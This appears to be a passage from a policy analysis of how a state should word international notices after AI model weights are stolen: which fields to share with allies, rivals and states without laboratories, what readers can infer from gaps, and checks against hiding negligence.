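Twelve months is a deliberately round figure, because a start date of 4 March would let readers infer roughly when the thief first got in. State A should also describe signs of intrusion that any user of the product could find, not the alarm that first alerted the laboratory.

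The investigation ends four months later, and State A publishes a short account:

> TLP:CLEAR. Investigators have confirmed that the copy was complete. The intruder used a flaw in an outside supplier's product and had no known help from staff. No update for the flaw existed at the time of the theft. State A is still withholding the means of detection and its remaining defences.

If the investigation had found the copy unusable, State A should have told other governments sooner, so that they could end costly emergency measures. It would first have had to consider whether the thief could still obtain the missing part.

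The table sets out the choices for each field. The division into fields and the labels are constructed.

| Field | Who needs it | Who could misuse it | Label | Release trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of loss | Every state | The thief, to hide the copy sooner | AMBER, later CLEAR | Within 24 hours, or up to 72 hours later during an attempt to stop the transfer |
| Model and dangerous capabilities | Every state, to prepare for misuse | Buyers and other thieves | AMBER, later CLEAR | Together with the fact of loss |
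| Completeness of the copy | Every state, to judge the urgency | The thief, to learn what the victim knows | AMBER, later CLEAR | A standard assumption on the first day; the finding once investigators confirm it |
| Identifiers for recognising the copy | Hosting companies, police and some laboratories | The thief, to disguise the copy | AMBER+STRICT | When a chosen recipient is ready to search |
| General type of route | Laboratories with similar equipment | Attackers looking for a place to start | AMBER for laboratories only, later CLEAR | When recipients can take a protective step |
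| Specific flaw | The manufacturer, then other users | Any attacker whose target has not fixed it | AMBER+STRICT for the manufacturer, later GREEN | An effective mitigation, or 90 days |
| Means of detection | A reviewer, or an ally that needs proof | The thief and rival intelligence services | Not in the notice; classified if shared | State A's consent |
| Remaining defences | A reviewer, if there is a dispute | Anyone planning another theft | Not in the notice | None |

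Identifiers are the hardest field to share widely. The simplest is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. A hosting company can compare hashes without seeing the weights. But if the thief changes one weight slightly, the hash changes completely and the model still works as before. A hash is therefore useful only while the thief does not know that anyone is searching for it.

A set of questions to which the model gives unusual answers would still identify it after small changes, though the thief could train the model to answer them differently. State A could keep the questions secret and offer to test suspicious services itself. But another government would then have to tell State A which service it suspected, and perhaps reveal an investigation of its own.

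### An ally with the same product

State B is an ally whose laboratories use the same controllers. It can have the controllers disconnected on the first day, which probably prevents a second theft. It can also search its hosting companies for the stolen copy if State A sends the hash.

B's engineers will guess that the flaw is in the controllers, since the advice makes little sense otherwise. B's intelligence service may guess the same and look for the flaw to use it against someone else. Paragraph 5 forbids this, but State A would probably not find out. The risk is still worth taking, because B's laboratories cannot protect themselves without the advice and ten days is a short time to exploit the flaw.

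State B may also want to know how State A detected the theft so that its own laboratories can use the same method, but State A should offer only general precautions.

### A rival with its own laboratories

State C is a rival with advanced laboratories and skilled hackers. If it did not steal the model, it can use the first notice to protect its hospitals and banks, as any other state can. But it also learns that a model with valuable abilities has been stolen, and it may try to buy or steal the copy.

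If C is the thief, it learns from the notice that State A has detected the theft, and it can estimate how long detection took. Suppose C's hackers finished copying the files on 3 May and the notice arrives on 20 May. Because the clause requires a notice within 24 hours of discovery, C can conclude that detection probably took 16 or 17 days, or a few days less if State A used the extra 72 hours. Changing the wording of the notice cannot conceal this. State A could make the estimate less precise by waiting a random number of days, but every other country would go unwarned in the meantime.

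It is difficult to decide whether to send C the advice about controllers. C's laboratories may have the same flaw, and a thief who stole their models too would endanger everyone, including State A. But C's hackers could use the advice against laboratories that had not yet disconnected the equipment. A reasonable compromise would be to wait until the other laboratories confirmed that they had disconnected it, which might take two or three days, and then send C the advice. This would leave C's laboratories exposed for a few days rather than ten.

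C may discover that others received the advice first, for instance from a company that operates in both countries. State A can make the delay seem less like an accusation by applying a published rule, like Microsoft's, based on each country's reporting laws.

### A state with no laboratories

State D has no AI developers and does not use the controllers, so it needs the first notice but not the details of the flaw. If D's own computers are poorly protected, sending it those details would add risk with no benefit.

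D may have too few experts to work out what "exploits unknown flaws in business software" means for a small power company, so a list of practical steps would help it more than extra detail about the theft. Without such advice, D might overreact, for example by blocking all of State A's AI services, which would not stop the thief.

D could become the most important recipient if the thief had rented a server there. State A would then give D's police the server's address and the hash before contacting anyone else, and use the 72-hour delay for the general notice. D would probably ask for evidence before seizing a foreign customer's property. State A could show D the connection records for that server without explaining what first made investigators suspicious.

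### What readers can learn from a gap

If states fill in the field for how a theft was detected only when the answer is harmless, readers can learn something from a blank. Suppose laboratories' own alarms uncover 80 of every 100 thefts, and intelligence services discover the other 20 by intercepting messages. If no notice ever explains how the theft was detected, a reader can only assume a 20% chance that someone intercepted the thief's messages.

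Now suppose that states mention the alarm in 60 of the 80 ordinary cases, because they see no harm in it, but never mention an interception. Forty notices then have a blank field, and 20 of them involve an interception, so the chance that a blank hides an interception rises to 50%. If states mentioned every alarm, a blank would prove that there had been an interception. These numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them. The safest rule is for every state to leave the field blank every time, even when mentioning an alarm seems harmless.

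When a gap in the notice might hide negligence, it is better for the gap to arouse suspicion. If careful governments routinely declare that no update existed before the theft, readers will wonder about a government that doesn't. The final notice should therefore always have a field for whether an update existed.

### How a state could hide negligence

Suppose the manufacturer had released an update five months before the theft, but the laboratory never installed it, and State A's officials knew and did nothing. The officials could withhold the flaw because other users might not have updated yet, and the dates because they would show how State A monitors its laboratories. Both reasons sound plausible, but leaving out both the flaw and the dates would hide the laboratory's and the officials' failure to act.

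Paragraph 4 makes this harder. Because an effective mitigation already existed, State A would have to disclose the flaw at once, and anyone could then look up the date of the update. State A might be tempted to claim that the flaw was new. The manufacturer would know that this was false, but might not want to contradict a government that buys its products.

The clause works much less well when the negligence concerns the defences themselves. If the laboratory had switched off an alarm because it produced too many false warnings, everything about that decision would count as defence detail, which State A may withhold indefinitely. Other states would never learn that a simple mistake had put them in danger. A security exception narrow enough to prevent this would also force careful states to describe alarms that still work.

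### Possible checks and their costs

The compulsory minimum in paragraph 2 rules out the worst abuse, complete silence. It does not reveal negligence, and it could do harm when disclosing the loss would expose a source. If State A knew of the theft only from an intercepted message, 72 hours might be too short to find another way to explain how it knew. It might then break the rule and say nothing, and other states would be unlikely to find out. A longer delay would reduce that temptation but leave everyone else unprepared for longer.

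A few fixed questions in the final notice would get more information from State A. It might have to say whether an update had been available for more than 30 days and whether the laboratory had met an agreed security standard. Yes-or-no answers would reveal little about how the defences work. But admitting that the laboratory fell short of the standard could attract other thieves, so State A should be allowed to finish its repairs before answering.

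The confidential reviewer in paragraph 6 could examine omissions that no short question covers, such as the alarm that someone switched off. State A and the state requesting the review would both have to approve the reviewer, as Scher and colleagues propose for inspectors. The reviewer would read the records on site, as Iran's safeguards agreement allows for sensitive plant designs, and would report only whether the omissions were justified.

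Appointing a reviewer would create one more person for an intelligence service to bribe or hack. State C could demand a review just to find out which official knew State A's secrets, or reject every candidate and then complain of a cover-up. A standing panel chosen before any theft would reduce arguments over appointments, but its members would be obvious targets. Even an honest verdict might not persuade a government that already distrusts the panel. Reviews would take weeks, so they could check a notice afterwards but could not improve the first warning.

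A sealed record would be easier to arrange. When State A finishes its full internal report, it could give the other parties a hash of the report and keep the text to itself. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents. If a dispute arose years later, a reviewer could recalculate the hash from the text and see whether anyone had rewritten the report. This would not show that the original report was true, and State A could still claim to have lost the text.

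States could test all of these arrangements before they needed them. Gekker and colleagues recommend simulating incidents such as model theft to test how well organisations detect them and coordinate a response, and to clarify who has authority to act. Governments could add a second team that receives only the notice and tries to work out the flaw, the alarm and any negligence. If the team succeeded, the drafters would know which sentence to change. The exercise would take up scarce experts' time, and a state would have to use an invented laboratory to avoid revealing details of a real one to the other participants.
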